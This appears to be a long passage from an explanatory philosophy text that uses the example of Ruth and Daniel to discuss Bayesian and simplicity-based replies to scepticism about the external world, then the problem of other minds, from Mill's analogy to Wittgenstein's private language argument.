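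One objection is that the real-world hypothesis (R) is as vague as the vat hypothesis (B). Someone with reliable senses could have lived on Mars or been an octopus, so R does not predict Ruth's kitchen either. Huemer replies that he compares the hypotheses only on broad features of experience, such as coherence. A harder objection is that R does not strictly predict even those. If the physical world consisted of qualities scattered at random through space and time, someone who perceived it accurately would experience noise. R therefore has to include the claim that lasting objects exist and obey laws. B includes this claim too, because brains, vats and computers are lasting objects. But B does not connect Ruth's experience with the objects around her vat, so it still gives her no reason to expect coherence.

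That reply does not work against a demon, who needs no lasting objects. Huemer deals with such hypotheses by imagining a philosopher who rejects Newton's theory of gravity and suggests that God moves the planets directly, along the paths astronomers observe. God could equally have chosen any of endlessly many alternatives, such as those paths until a certain New Year's Day and different ones afterwards, so the observed paths are extremely improbable on this suggestion. Similarly, a demon could change the regularities in Ruth's experience at any moment. This is a good objection if we assume nothing about the demon except his power. But R also has to assume that the world is stable, as Hasan pointed out, and a sceptic can assume that the demon has equally steady habits. Ruth then has to ask which assumption was more probable to begin with.

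### Paying for a better prediction

The sceptic can also improve the vat hypothesis by adding that the scientists give Ruth coherent experiences. The new hypothesis predicts C with certainty. But it is the conjunction of B and C, so its prior is

P(B and C) = P(B) × P(C | B)

If R and B each have a prior of 0.1, then P(B and C) is 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001, while P(R and C) is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. Both hypotheses now predict C with certainty, but the real world is still 800 times as probable. The sceptic does no better by adding the scientists' aims, or every detail of Ruth's experience down to the chip in her cup. Huemer sums this up in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value* as "no free lunch", since any addition lowers the prior by at least the factor by which it raises the likelihood.

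White's objection to dogmatism used a vat hypothesis tailored to predict that Ruth would seem to see her hands, so having that experience could only make the hypothesis more probable. But a hypothesis that specific is improbable before she has any experience, and a vaguer vat hypothesis does not predict what she experiences.

It may seem strange to ask how probable a hypothesis was before Ruth had any experience. Gonnerman and Waterman discuss this difficulty in Pinillos's account of why we doubt. According to his better rule, if you did not already know something, you can't come to know it from evidence that you were certain to get even if it was false. If the evidence is all of Ruth's experience, then when she was barely sentient she would need to have been confident that she was not in a vat. Pinillos doubts that people have any definite degree of confidence about such things at that age.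 Huemer avoids the problem because his priors are logical probabilities of the kind Keynes believed in, which do not describe anybody's state of mind.

Huemer relies partly on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The answer can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose someone drove 100 miles in one to two hours, and therefore at 50 to 100 miles an hour. If all durations are equally likely, the chance that the journey took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If all speeds are equally likely, it is 2/3, because any speed above about 67 miles an hour is fast enough, and those speeds make up two thirds of the range. Huemer thinks 2/3 is correct, since the speed explains the duration and not the other way round. For the same reason, he would rather apply the principle to the scientists' aims than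 to the experiences that result from them. He has no general method for choosing the right division, but thinks it is up to the sceptic to find one that favours the vat hypothesis.

A sceptic could refuse to assign any probabilities. Huemer answers that if nobody can tell how probable the real world is, the sceptic cannot tell that Ruth's belief in it is unjustified. This is a fair answer to a sceptic who claims that she has no justification, but not to one who only asks what her justification is.

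### Layers of deception

Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, sets likelihoods aside. He compares hypotheses that entail Ruth's exact experience, so that only their priors can differ, and tests two arguments that simpler hypotheses have higher priors. Both come from Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*

The argument that Bradley calls Bounded Asymmetry starts from the fact that there is a simplest theory of any subject but no most complicated one, since it is always possible to add something. The probabilities of all the levels of complexity must add up to 1, and with infinitely many levels this is possible only if the probability eventually falls towards zero. For example, level 1 might have a probability of 1/2, level 2 of 1/4, level 3 of 1/8, and so on. Mathematically, the probability could instead rise to a peak at level 3 before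 declining, but Huemer thinks such a peak would seem arbitrary, since there is nothing special about level 3.

Bradley applies this to deception by considering deceptions nested inside one another. At level 1, nobody ever builds a realistic simulation. At level 2, someone builds one, and at level 3, the people inside it build another. Dreams can also contain dreams, and a greater demon can deceive a lesser one. Even a Boltzmann brain could belong to such a series, because a whole laboratory, with a vat and a mistaken scientist, might form by chance. If each added layer makes a hypothesis less probable, the most probable single hypothesis is that there is no deception.

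But Ruth wants to know whether the real world is more probable than all the deceptions together. That depends on how fast the probability falls from level to level, which the argument doesn't determine. If the probability halves at each level, level 1 has 1/2 and the others together have 1/2. If each level is nine tenths as probable as the one before, level 1 has only 1/10 and the others together have 9/10. Bradley concludes that the argument gives some support to the real world, but that the simulated possibilities together are more probable.

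This comparison may be slightly unfair to Ruth, because a world that contains a simulation also contains the people who built it, and she might be one of them. The real-world hypothesis could then be true at level 2 as well. This helps her little if simulated people greatly outnumber everyone else, as they do in Bostrom's argument. Bradley notes that Bounded Asymmetry also makes it less probable that there are any simulations for Bostrom's reasoning to apply to.

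The Numerousness argument favors each simple theory without assuming that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated. Suppose the truth is equally likely to be among three simple theories or among five complicated ones. Each simple theory then has a probability of 1/6 and each complicated one 1/10. Bradley uses Newton's laws to explain why there are more ways to be deceived. If there is only one universe, the laws either hold in it or do not, which makes two possibilities. If there is also a simulated universe, they may or may not hold there too, which makes four. If the two groups are equally probable, each possibility has a probability of 1/4 with one universe and 1/8 with two.

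Each particular deception is therefore less probable than its undeceived rival, but the group of deceptions is exactly as probable as before. Bradley calls the gains from both arguments modest and thinks that scepticism remains a serious alternative, though he allows that they might add up to more when combined with other arguments. Huemer's likelihood argument is an obvious candidate, because requiring a vat hypothesis to entail Ruth's exact experience raises its likelihood only by lowering its prior, as the calculation with 0.0001 shows.

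Some philosophers doubt that simplicity has this kind of evidential value. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, argues that a simpler theory is not always more probable, other things being equal. McIntyre argues that scientists have good reason to prefer simple models because complicated ones tend to fit the noise in their data, but that philosophical data are not noisy in this way. Huemer concludes that simplicity typically has no evidential value in philosophy. He thinks the most promising defence of simplicity in science concerns likelihoods. Any three points on a graph lie on or very near some parabola, but few sets of three lie on a straight line, so a straight line that fits the points is more impressive. A vat hypothesis that could fit any experience is like a curve with too many adjustable parameters.

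In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel puts the probability of all radically sceptical scenarios combined, including that he is dreaming or came into existence a few moments ago, at about 1 per cent. The example of a lottery ticket suggests that even so low a probability may not settle whether Ruth is justified in rejecting them, since a ticket's low chance of winning does not seem to justify believing that it will lose. Huemer thinks the lottery is a special case, because you know that some ticket will win, and you have the same reason for thinking that ticket will lose as you have for any other. Ruth does not know that one of the sceptical hypotheses is true, so her reasons for rejecting them are different.

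### Shadows on a cube

In *Impressions and the External World*, a chapter of his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach imagines people who live inside a huge cube with walls of white cloth. The sun casts the shadows of birds outside onto the ceiling, and mirrors cast a second set of shadows onto one of the walls. The people cannot see or hear the birds, and they cannot reach the walls. One of them looks through a telescope and notices that the shadows come in pairs. If a shadow on the ceiling loses its tail in a fight, a similar shadow on the wall loses its tail at the same moment. Reichenbach thinks that someone like Copernicus would then explain each pair by a single bird outside the cube.

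If the shadows were unrelated, such coincidences would be very unlikely, so the likelihoods strongly favour the birds over chance. But an opponent can propose that each shadow on the ceiling acts directly on its partner on the wall. This theory predicts all future shadows as well as the bird theory does. Reichenbach answers that it is still less probable. Whenever the people have seen dark spots change together like this before, a third thing has cast both, so a third thing is probably casting these too. Sober (2011) notes in *Reichenbach's cubical universe and the problem of the external world* that Reichenbach starts with an argument from likelihoods and then moves to one that also needs priors.

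Ruth cannot justify this prior as Reichenbach does. The people in the cube have seen shadows alongside the things that cast them, but she has never observed an experience alongside its external cause. Sober tries to strengthen the argument by considering the effects of interventions. On a beach, he sees the waves break and hears them crash. If he shuts his eyes he still hears them, and if he blocks his ears he still sees them. Neither experience seems to cause the other, so they probably have a common cause.

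The common cause of someone's sights and sounds might lie in his own mind, for example in his intention to go to the beach. Sober replies that the sights and sounds match more closely than the intention would explain. But someone who believes only in experiences could say that earlier sights and sounds jointly cause later ones. Hohwy (2017) points out in *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* that a demon would also be a common cause.

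Correlated events do not always have a common cause. Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen for centuries, presumably for separate reasons. Bradley suggests that we prefer common causes because they are simpler, as one thing outside the cube is simpler than two. If each thing may be alive or not, there are two possibilities with one thing outside and four with two. By the same count, however, nothing outside the cube is simpler still. To favour the bird over shadows that act on each other, Bradley would also have to show that a law connecting the shadows adds more complexity than a bird does.

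### Simplicity as the length of a program

Counting birds or layers of deception is a crude way to measure simplicity. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed an exact measure, based on computer programs. To apply it to Ruth, suppose that a long string *x* of zeros and ones records everything she has seen, heard and felt. Choose a programming language that can express any computation and that marks where each program ends. The probability of *x* is then

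*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−*l*(*p*))

where the sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and *l*(*p*) is the length of the program in bits. If you wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, 2^(−*l*(*p*)) would be your chance of writing that particular program. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs contribute most. To predict Ruth's next experience, one compares the probabilities of the different ways in which the string could continue. No computer can calculate *M* exactly, but it can still serve as a standard.

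A program that only lists Ruth's experiences would have to be about as long as the list. A much shorter program might calculate how a world of objects changes over time, including what Russell's cat does while nobody is looking, and then pick out what reaches Ruth's eyes and ears. A program for the vat might also have to calculate what the scientists' computer and its wires do. If this took 50 extra bits, the program's weight would be smaller by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion.

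The sceptic can reply that the vat program could leave out the computer and calculate only the world Ruth seems to live in, which would make it identical to the real-world program. The measure depends only on the calculation that yields her experience, whether it is carried out by matter, a computer or a demon's thoughts. It therefore counts against sceptical hypotheses with superfluous machinery, but does not distinguish the real world from a sceptical hypothesis with the same structure.

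Program lengths also depend on the chosen language. Someone could design a language in which one short command describes a vat with all its equipment, while describing a table takes thousands of bits. But the effect of this choice is provably limited. For any two suitable languages, there is a fixed number *c* such that every program in one has an equivalent in the other that is at most *c* bits longer, because a translator can be written in *c* bits. The probabilities of any string under the two languages therefore differ by a factor of at most 2^*c*.

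For rival scientific theories, a fixed difference matters less and less as evidence comes in, because the theories make different predictions. But if the vat and the real world always predict the same experiences, no evidence can offset a head start that the language gave one of them. If *c* is larger than 50, a change of language could reverse the result in the example. Ruth would naturally choose a language with short names for cups and tables rather than vats, but she can't defend this by saying that cups and tables are what exist. Douven (2009), however, argues in *Can the skepticism debate be resolved?* that the sceptic is too restrictive about what counts as evidence and which inferences are allowed, and that on more reasonable views experience could settle the debate.

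### Perception as inference

Some scientists think that perception is an inference about causes. In 1878 the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz explained what he had meant by calling such processes "unconscious inferences". On his account, we forget our past experiences, but they leave behind a rule that we apply to each new sensation without noticing, much as adults understand their native language without remembering the examples from which they learned it. Helmholtz didn't think this ruled out scepticism. He could not see how to refute even the view that life is a dream, though he thought one could show it to be highly improbable.

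Predictive processing, a modern version of this idea, holds that the brain contains a model of what causes sensory signals. The brain uses the model to predict the signals and reduces its prediction errors by revising the model or moving the body. Hohwy gives the example of hearing a sound and supposing that a train is coming, in which case the sound should grow louder and then fade. If it does, the model gains support. The brain only approximates Bayes' rule, because applying it exactly would take too much computation.

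The brain's supposed inference starts from signals in the nerves, and Ruth's experience of the cup is part of the result. Ruth needs an inference that starts from that experience and tells her whether anything lies behind it. The theory also assumes that the signals have causes outside the brain. Part of its support comes from anatomy, such as the many connections that run back from higher levels of the brain towards the senses. If Ruth is in a vat, she knows of this evidence only through the computer. The theory may explain why she believes in the cup without thinking about it, but it cannot give her an independent reason to think the belief is true.

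Hohwy argues that if the brain works by minimising errors in its predictions, scepticism follows, because a brain that has only its own signals to go on cannot tell a world of trains and trees from a demon who produces the same signals. Some philosophers hope to escape this conclusion by emphasising action. Hohwy replies that someone who raises her arm can check only whether she gets the sensations she expected, and a demon could supply those too. But he adds that a demon who wants to keep her alive and deceived has to respond to what she does, because otherwise her predictions would keep failing. She therefore influences whatever causes her experience, even if it is a demon.

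## Inferring other minds from behaviour

Suppose Ruth has inferred from her experience that lasting objects exist, including the cup, the table and Daniel's body. She sees his fingers touch the hot cup, his hand jerk back and his face tighten. She does not see his pain, and her inference supports only conclusions about bodies and how they move.

Ruth knows roughly how to settle the thin problem of other minds, such as whether Daniel is in pain or only teasing her. She can look for a blister, or see whether he holds his hand under the cold tap when he thinks she has left the room. These tests do not help with the thick problem, whether he has a mind at all, because a body without experience could also blister and walk to the tap. Solving the thick problem might do little for the thin one, since Ruth could be certain that Daniel has feelings without knowing what he feels now. According to the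 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers used to pay little or no attention to whether solving one problem would help with the other, because they were preoccupied with the threat of solipsism.

### Violets and marigolds

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke described a doubt that asking and watching might never settle. Suppose that violets give one man the colour experience that marigolds give another, and vice versa. Both men learned as children to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so they sort flowers in the same way and never disagree about a name. Locke thought nobody could discover the difference, "because one man's mind could not pass into another man's body". He still believed that people's experiences of the same object are mostly very similar, and said there were many reasons for thinking so, but did not give them.

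Such a swap would probably show in what people said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* points out that the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. If Daniel's colours were swapped, he would say the most vivid things he calls blue are lighter than the most vivid things he calls yellow, and Ruth would say the opposite. People can also distinguish more shades between blue and red than between yellow and green, so if Daniel's whole range of colours were reversed, he would fail to tell apart some bluish reds that look different to Ruth.

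Sydney Shoemaker avoided this difficulty by imagining people who see only black, white and grey, a scale that could be reversed without leaving any trace. Ned Block suggested creatures whose colour experience lacks the irregularities of ours. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reply to both that any possible range of colours must be irregular somewhere. So it is unsettled whether colour experiences could be swapped undetectably.

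Block claims that we simply do not know whether other people's colours are swapped relative to ours. Even if he is right, this doubt does not extend to everything in another person's mind. Someone who believed that the shop was shut would not set off to buy milk there, so a difference in belief tends to show in behaviour, while a difference in colour experience might not. Swapping pain and pleasure is also hard to imagine, because someone who enjoyed touching hot cups would have no reason to stop.

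### The missing link

Reid is apparently the first philosopher who often wrote of "other minds". He thought that Descartes' starting point led to solipsism, because someone who begins with only their own ideas can never come to know that anyone else exists. He held that belief in other minds is innate and self-evident and needs no argument. Mill answered him in 1865 by giving an argument for other minds. Mill especially needed one, because he thought that objects such as tables were permanent possibilities of sensation for people in general, which presupposes that other people exist.

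Applied to Ruth, his argument runs:

1. When Ruth burns herself, an injury to her body leads to a feeling of pain, and the pain leads her to wince and cry out.
2. Daniel has a body like hers, and she has observed both the burn and the wince.
3. So there is probably a feeling of pain between them in his case too.

Ruth knows all three links of the chain in herself but only the outer two in Daniel, so she infers the middle one by analogy. Mill did not think that analogy was strong evidence on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that it supplies a hypothesis, which further observations then confirm. For example, Ruth might see Daniel handle hot cups more carefully next time.

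Dharmakīrti had used a similar argument some twelve centuries earlier. His treatise, which survives only in a Tibetan translation, is one of the first Buddhist works devoted to the subject, according to Katsura's *Dharmakīrti's Santānāntarasiddhi*. Ruth knows that her intentions come before her speech and movement. She also perceives speech and movement that her intentions did not produce, so she infers that somebody else's did. Dharmakīrti held that inference can establish only what is general, so on his account Ruth learns that there is another intention, but not exactly what it is like. His argument is therefore better suited to the thick problem than to the thin one.

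Ratnakīrti, an eleventh-century Buddhist philosopher, thought the inference failed even as a general one. When we infer a fire from smoke on a distant hill, we could walk over and see the fire, but nobody can see another person's intention. The intentions Ruth has found behind actions are ones she can observe, and an intention she could never observe would be a very different kind of thing. Ratnakīrti compared such an intention to the "fire" of digestion, which nobody sees and which is not the kind of fire that makes smoke.

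He also argued that to know that two things are distinct, one has to be aware of both. Ruth is aware only of her own mind, so she has no basis for separating it from another. Without that boundary there is no basis for the idea of "my own mind" either, so Ratnakīrti did not conclude that only his own mind existed. He thought that other people exist in the everyday sense, but that ultimately there is only undivided consciousness. Perrett (2017), in *Buddhist idealism and the problem of other minds*, concludes that Dharmakīrti was asking how we know about other minds, while Ratnakīrti was asking how we can even have the idea of one. Norman Malcolm raised a related worry in the twentieth century when he denied that anyone learns what pain is from their own case.

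### A conclusion nobody can check

Ratnakīrti's comparison with smoke anticipates a standard modern objection to the argument from analogy, which is that Ruth can never check its conclusion. Ayer pointed out that this does not depend on where she is standing. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that a sound argument of this kind needs an independently established correlation. Ruth does have one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies, because she has observed burns, pains and winces together in herself.

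We accept some conclusions that nobody is going to check directly. For example, we infer what a distant star consists of by comparing its light with the light from gases in a laboratory. A critic who insists that the conclusion itself must also be open to checking can reply that someone might fetch a sample of the star in principle, whereas Ruth could not inspect Daniel's pain even in principle. But it is unclear why that difference should affect the evidence she has now. Carl Wellman argued that the possibility of getting more evidence later cannot alter the strength of present evidence. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson added in 1972 that if Ruth could verify the conclusion, she could also refute it. The possibility of checking would therefore give her no more reason to believe it.

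These replies show that Ruth's evidence can have value even if she cannot check the conclusion, but they do not give her a record of success. People have confirmed many inferences about things that were out of sight at the time, such as a fire behind a hill, but nobody has ever confirmed one about another person's mind by looking. The strength of Ruth's inference therefore depends largely on how much she can learn from her own case.

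### One case

Philosophy Talk, an American radio programme, illustrates the other standard objection with two hundred similar cars on a freeway. You see a box of tissues on the front seat of one car and infer that the others have one too. That is plainly a bad inference, and Ruth likewise seems to be generalising about billions of people from one.

Ayer replied that Ruth has far more than one case. She has found pain behind her winces thousands of times, in many different circumstances, and sound generalisations often rest on instances that all have something in common. Hyslop and Jackson objected that thousands of observations of herself support only the claim that minds accompany many instances of human behaviour, which would be true even if all those instances were Ruth's and nobody she met had a mind. She needs to conclude that minds accompany the behaviour of every body that acts much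 as hers does. Sober (2000) similarly argues in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* that drawing a thousand balls from one urn gives you no evidence about the next urn unless the contents of the two are connected.

Yet a single case is sometimes enough to support an inference. *Analogies and Other Minds* argues that the one-case objection misunderstands how analogies work. If you looked under the bonnet of one of the two hundred cars and found a motor, you could reasonably infer that the others had motors too, because a motor makes a car go. Finding a box of tissues would not support the same inference, since the tissues play no part in making the car go. Ruth therefore has to ask whether a mind is more like the motor or the tissues.

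Hyslop and Jackson thought that it was like the motor. In their view we need many cases only when one is too few to establish a causal link, and Ruth can establish the link between mind and behaviour in herself. When she has a headache she lies down, and when a painkiller stops it she gets up again. In his later work Hyslop saw a problem with applying this to Daniel. To get from Daniel's wince to his pain, she would have to assume that like effects have like causes, which is false in general. A fever may come from influenza or malaria, and a wince might have a purely physical cause. The safe principle is that like causes have like effects, so Hyslop turned the argument round:

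1. Certain states of Ruth's body, in particular of her brain, cause her to feel pain.
2. Like causes have like effects.
3. Daniel's body is now in a similar state.
4. So he feels pain.

This is a better argument than Mill's, but it works only if the two bodies are alike in the right respects. Stemmer (1987) reports in *The Hypothesis of Other Minds* that the Australian philosopher Robert Pargetter was especially struck by one difference, which is that all Ruth's evidence is about her and the conclusion is about somebody else. Hyslop can answer that laws of nature do not mention particular people, so being Ruth cannot be what makes a brain state painful. But her brain also has many features that Daniel's lacks, and she cannot tell from a single brain which of them matter. Ruth can rule some out by noticing that burns hurt whether she is tired or rested, old or young, but she cannot do this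 with features she has had all her life.

Sober thinks we should look to common causes for an answer to the problem of other minds. It seems sensible to infer from your own navel that other people have navels, but silly to infer from your own purple bow tie that they own purple bow ties. Your own case alone doesn't tell you which kind of inference you are making. You also need background knowledge about whether a common cause, such as shared ancestry, connects you with the others.

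Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth and Daniel both inherited their response to burns from a distant ancestor. The ancestor was equally likely to have felt pain or to have had a mechanism that produced the same behaviour without feeling. Each line of descent had a 0.9 probability of ending with the ancestor's mechanism and a 0.1 probability of ending with the other. Before Ruth considers her own experience, the probability that Daniel feels pain is 0.5. The probability that they have the same mechanism, because both lines kept the ancestor's or both changed, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Since Ruth knows that she feels pain, the probability that Daniel does rises to 0.82. If nothing connected the two lines, it would stay at 0.5 however many times she had felt pain.

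The calculation shows that the number of Ruth's own pains is not what matters. But it needs the figure of nine in ten, and Sober allows that Ruth may need some tentative opinion about who has a mental trait to judge how far it is inherited. He is asking how much her own case should add to what she already thinks about other people, so he lets her start with such opinions, whereas a sceptic about the thick problem does not. Ruth can reply that she has seen children inherit the shape of their parents' hands and faces, and that medical books describe the same nerves in everyone. She would still need Hyslop's principle to infer similar feelings from similar nerves.

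### Minds as the best explanation

Pargetter argued in 1984 that we can avoid these difficulties if we treat minds as physicists treat electrons, accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence. In his example, a man has a deep, bleeding cut in his hand. He clutches the hand, looks pale and tense, groans, and says that it hurts. Pargetter thinks the best explanation is that the man is in pain, and that his pain is much like ours in similar circumstances. The evidence is what the man does, so the argument does not generalise from one case. It could also apply to beings who behave very differently from us, so it matters to the debate about non-human minds.

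Pargetter considers three rival hypotheses and finds them all implausible. One is that God works other people like puppets. This has the same weakness as the demon hypothesis about the external world. To make Daniel drop a hot cup and not a cold one, God has to plan Daniel's behaviour as if Daniel felt things, so the hypothesis includes everything in the ordinary explanation and adds a planner. The puppet hypothesis is harder to dismiss for someone who already thinks that God produces all our sensory experience. Henkel argues that Berkeley, who held this view, could not establish that any finite minds existed besides his own.

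Another rival hypothesis is that Ruth is the only person with a mind. Two similar people would then wince in the same way for quite different reasons, and that difference would need explaining. This is a good reply, but it relies on Ruth's knowledge that pain causes her own wince. The remaining hypothesis is that other people have mental states entirely different from hers. If some inner state makes Daniel wince and reach for the tap, it explains his behaviour equally well whether it feels like Ruth's pain or unlike anything she has ever felt. She can say it is simpler to suppose that he feels her kind of pain, but she knows of that kind only because she has felt it.

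Andrew Melnyk made an objection of this sort in 1994. He argued that ordinary people, who know how others behave but nothing about what goes on in their brains, could not reasonably infer from this evidence that other minds exist without drawing on their own case. Nobody has to consult their own case to believe in electrons, so the parallel with physics fails. Melnyk did not reject explanation altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that a complete answer to the problem "may have to incorporate several" approaches, and readers usually take him to combine explanation with analogy.

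A functionalist might hope to do without the combination. If pain is whatever state injury typically causes and that typically causes wincing, then observing injuries and winces should be enough. Hyslop replies that a theory of mind has to be true of every mind. Ruth cannot know that functionalism is true of Daniel's mind before she knows that he has one, and she will have relied on her own experience to test the theory. Hyslop thinks that this applies to every theory of mind, so that none of them makes the problem easier.

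### Whether pain does any work

Stemmer accepts Pargetter's method but argues that it leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the man with the cut hand cuts his leg another day and clutches it, and later eats a cookie with obvious pleasure. To explain this, Pargetter must suppose that the man has been in three different mental states. But cutting certain nerve pathways often makes an injured person groan less, and some kinds of brain damage change what people seem to believe, so a full explanation must include brain states as well as mental states. According to Stemmer, we can then drop the mental states, treat the brain states as the direct causes of the behaviour, and still predict everything we predicted before. This explanation is simpler and therefore better. The same reasoning would not eliminate electrons, because without them physicists could predict less or would need a more complicated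 theory.

Physiology supports him on at least one point, since a spinal reflex starts to pull a person's hand away from a hot surface before the person feels any pain. The man's statement "I am in pain" does not help Pargetter either, because brain states also cause the man to say it.

Stemmer applies the argument to his own mind too. When he is in pain, he writes, he is merely in a particular neurological state, which he is willing to keep calling "pain". But if "pain" is a name for that state, then Daniel is in pain whenever he is in that state, and Stemmer has not removed pain from the explanation. If Stemmer instead means that feelings do not exist, what Ruth feels when she picks up the cup is a counterexample.

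Chalmers' zombies are beings physically identical to people, molecule for molecule, but without experience. Daniel's zombie twin would burn its fingers, wince and complain for the same physical reasons as Daniel. Everything Ruth could observe, including a scan of his brain, would be just as likely if he were a zombie. The two hypotheses therefore have equal likelihoods in Bayes' rule, and only their priors can make one more probable than the other.

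Physicalists, who think that everything is physical, deny that there could be a zombie. On one version of their view, pain is a certain process in the brain. There could not be a lake full of H₂O that contains no water, because water is H₂O, though someone who knows no chemistry can imagine one. Similarly, a body in which the pain process is going on is in pain, even if we can imagine otherwise. Pain then does explain the wince, because pain is the brain process that causes the wince, and removing pain from the explanation would remove the cause.

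Joseph Levine, a physicalist himself, thinks that this leaves an "explanatory gap". A complete physical account of seeing red does not seem to explain why it feels as it does rather than like seeing green. He thinks the main sign of the gap is that we can conceive of zombies. Frank Jackson's story of Mary connects the gap to Ruth's problem. Mary has spent her life in a black and white room, where she has learned all the science of colour vision. When she goes outside and sees a blue sky, she seems to learn something new. Before that, she could have known every detail of Daniel's brain without knowing what blue was like for him. Stemmer answers that Mary has only entered a new neurological state, which may be true. But Ruth wants to know which of Daniel's states are painful, and she learns this by having some of them herself. If Daniel's brain does what hers does, physicalism makes his pain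 unmysterious, but she still has to start from her own case.

Dualists think that experience is something over and above the physical. Those who believe that it acts on the brain can use Pargetter's argument as it stands, because on their view brain processes alone do not fully explain why Daniel winces. But they have to accept that some events in his brain lack a sufficient physical cause, and physiologists have not found such events. Other dualists think that the brain produces experience but that experience has no physical effects. Daniel's pain would then affect nothing that Ruth sees, so they cannot use Pargetter's argument. They can still use Hyslop's, because if Ruth's brain causes her to feel pain, a brain in a similar state should have the same effect in Daniel.

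Chalmers thinks that zombies are possible in the sense that they involve no contradiction, and that experience is therefore not physical. But he also thinks that basic laws of nature connect physical processes with experience, so a world with our laws contains no zombies. In 1996 he wrote that we seem unlikely to find a better answer to scepticism about other minds than the argument from best explanation.

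On his view, though, Daniel's brain explains the wince. Ruth still has to explain why her own feelings follow the state of her body so regularly. A law connecting a certain kind of brain process with pain would explain this. If the law holds for all brains with that kind of process, Daniel feels pain too. If it holds only for Ruth's, it has to mention her or some peculiarity of her brain, for no apparent reason. Stemmer's crossing-out no longer makes the theory simpler, because Ruth needs a law for her own pain anyway, and extending it to Daniel adds no new kind of thing.

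This combines the best of the two traditions. Ruth relies on her own case, as Mill did, and on the simplicity of a hypothesis, as Pargetter did. The one-case objection still has some force, because many laws fit what she knows about herself, including one that covers only people with her blood group. To reject that law, she has to assume that a simpler law is more likely to be true, though she may already have made that assumption in reasoning about cups and tables.

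The argument is less useful to Ruth in Locke's example of the flowers. Locke supposed that the two men's organs had a "different structure", so a law that links similar brains with similar experiences does not rule out his case. Ruth would have to compare Daniel's eyes and brain with her own and know which differences affect how a violet looks.

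## Knowing other minds without inference

Mill and Hyslop assumed that Ruth knows what pain is because she has felt it, and that she has to infer whether Daniel feels something similar when he winces. Other philosophers, many of them inspired by Wittgenstein, reject this picture of a mind hidden behind behaviour. Some argue that if it were right, Ruth could not even form the thought that Daniel is in pain. Others argue that she can often see that he is in pain, or learn it from him, without inferring it.

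### Thinking of someone else's pain

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein remarked that imagining someone else's pain on the model of one's own is "none too easy a thing to do". Ruth can easily imagine her pain moving from her hand to her arm. But if she imagined it moving on into Daniel's hand, she would only be imagining that she felt pain there. To think of his pain, she has to start from pains that she feels and arrive at one that she doesn't. Philosophers call this difficulty the conceptual problem of other minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Thomas Nagel's view that this is the interesting problem, rather than the problem of knowledge.

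Explaining Daniel's pain as the same thing that Ruth has when she is in pain is, according to Wittgenstein, like explaining "It is 5 o'clock on the sun" by saying that the sun then has the same time as we have at 5 o'clock. The time of day on earth depends on the sun's position in the sky, so "5 o'clock" has no clear meaning on the sun, and adding "the same" doesn't give it one. If Ruth learned what pain is only by introspection, her concept of pain includes, as McGinn puts it, a way of thinking about her experience that nobody else has. It is hard to see how she could apply that concept to Daniel.

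Hyslop thinks there is little to this problem, and the comparison with the sun is less decisive than it looks. We can say what is missing on the sun, which is a sun overhead. Anyone who claims that Ruth's idea of pain cannot apply to Daniel should say what is missing in his case. Ruth can think about the pain she will have at the dentist's next week, so she can think of pains she is not feeling. But that pain will still be hers, so to think of Daniel's pain she also needs the idea of another subject. In any case, the problem does not help a sceptic, because someone who cannot understand the claim that Daniel is in pain cannot doubt it either.

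### The diary of a sensation

Wittgenstein also attacked the idea that anyone could learn what a word like "pain" means just by attending to a sensation. Suppose Ruth has a recurring sensation with no outward signs and decides to write "S" in her diary whenever it comes. She can't explain "S" in ordinary words, because then other people could understand it too. Instead she concentrates on the sensation as she writes the letter, as if pointing to it inwardly.

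Wittgenstein imagines a diarist who writes "S" whenever she has a certain sensation. If "S" is a word, she must be able to use it wrongly, for instance by writing it when she has a different kind of sensation. But her only test of whether the sensation is the same kind is whether it seems the same to her. "Whatever is going to seem right to me is right," Wittgenstein wrote, and he concluded that we can't talk about "right" here. Philosophers call this the private language argument. Malcolm used it against the argument from analogy, which starts from the claim that I know from my own case what pain is.

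One objection is that Ruth can check Thursday's sensation against her memory of Monday's. Wittgenstein compared checking one memory against another to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. Ayer replied in 1954 that every check has to stop somewhere. If Ruth asks Daniel whether a flower is the same blue as yesterday's, she has to recognise the sound he makes as a "yes". If she can recognise a sound correctly without a further check, it is unclear why she can't do the same with a sensation.

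A defender of the argument can answer that somebody could correct Ruth about the sound, even if nobody does, whereas nobody could ever correct her about S. Judith Jarvis Thomson objected in 1964 that this kind of reasoning depends on the principle that a statement has meaning only if someone could find out whether it is true. Few philosophers now accept that principle. The better defence is that Ruth never settled what "the same" was to mean. Her two sensations are alike in some ways and different in others, and concentrating on the earlier one did not settle which likeness matters. But pointing at a cup also doesn't settle whether one means its shape, its colour or its use. The way people go on to use the word "cup" settles that, and philosophers still disagree about whether one person's use could be enough.

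Wittgenstein's private language argument does not deny that Ruth has sensations. He later imagines that the diarist, who writes "S" whenever she has a certain sensation, discovers with an instrument that her blood pressure rises each time. The letter then has a use, because she can tell people from her sensation alone that her blood pressure is going up. "Pain" was never a private word as "S" originally was, since adults taught it to Ruth when she fell over and cried. But parents who felt nothing could have taught her the word in the same way, as long as they behaved like ordinary parents. So even if the argument succeeds in showing that "pain" has public rules, it does not show that Daniel is ever in pain.

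### Strawson on persons

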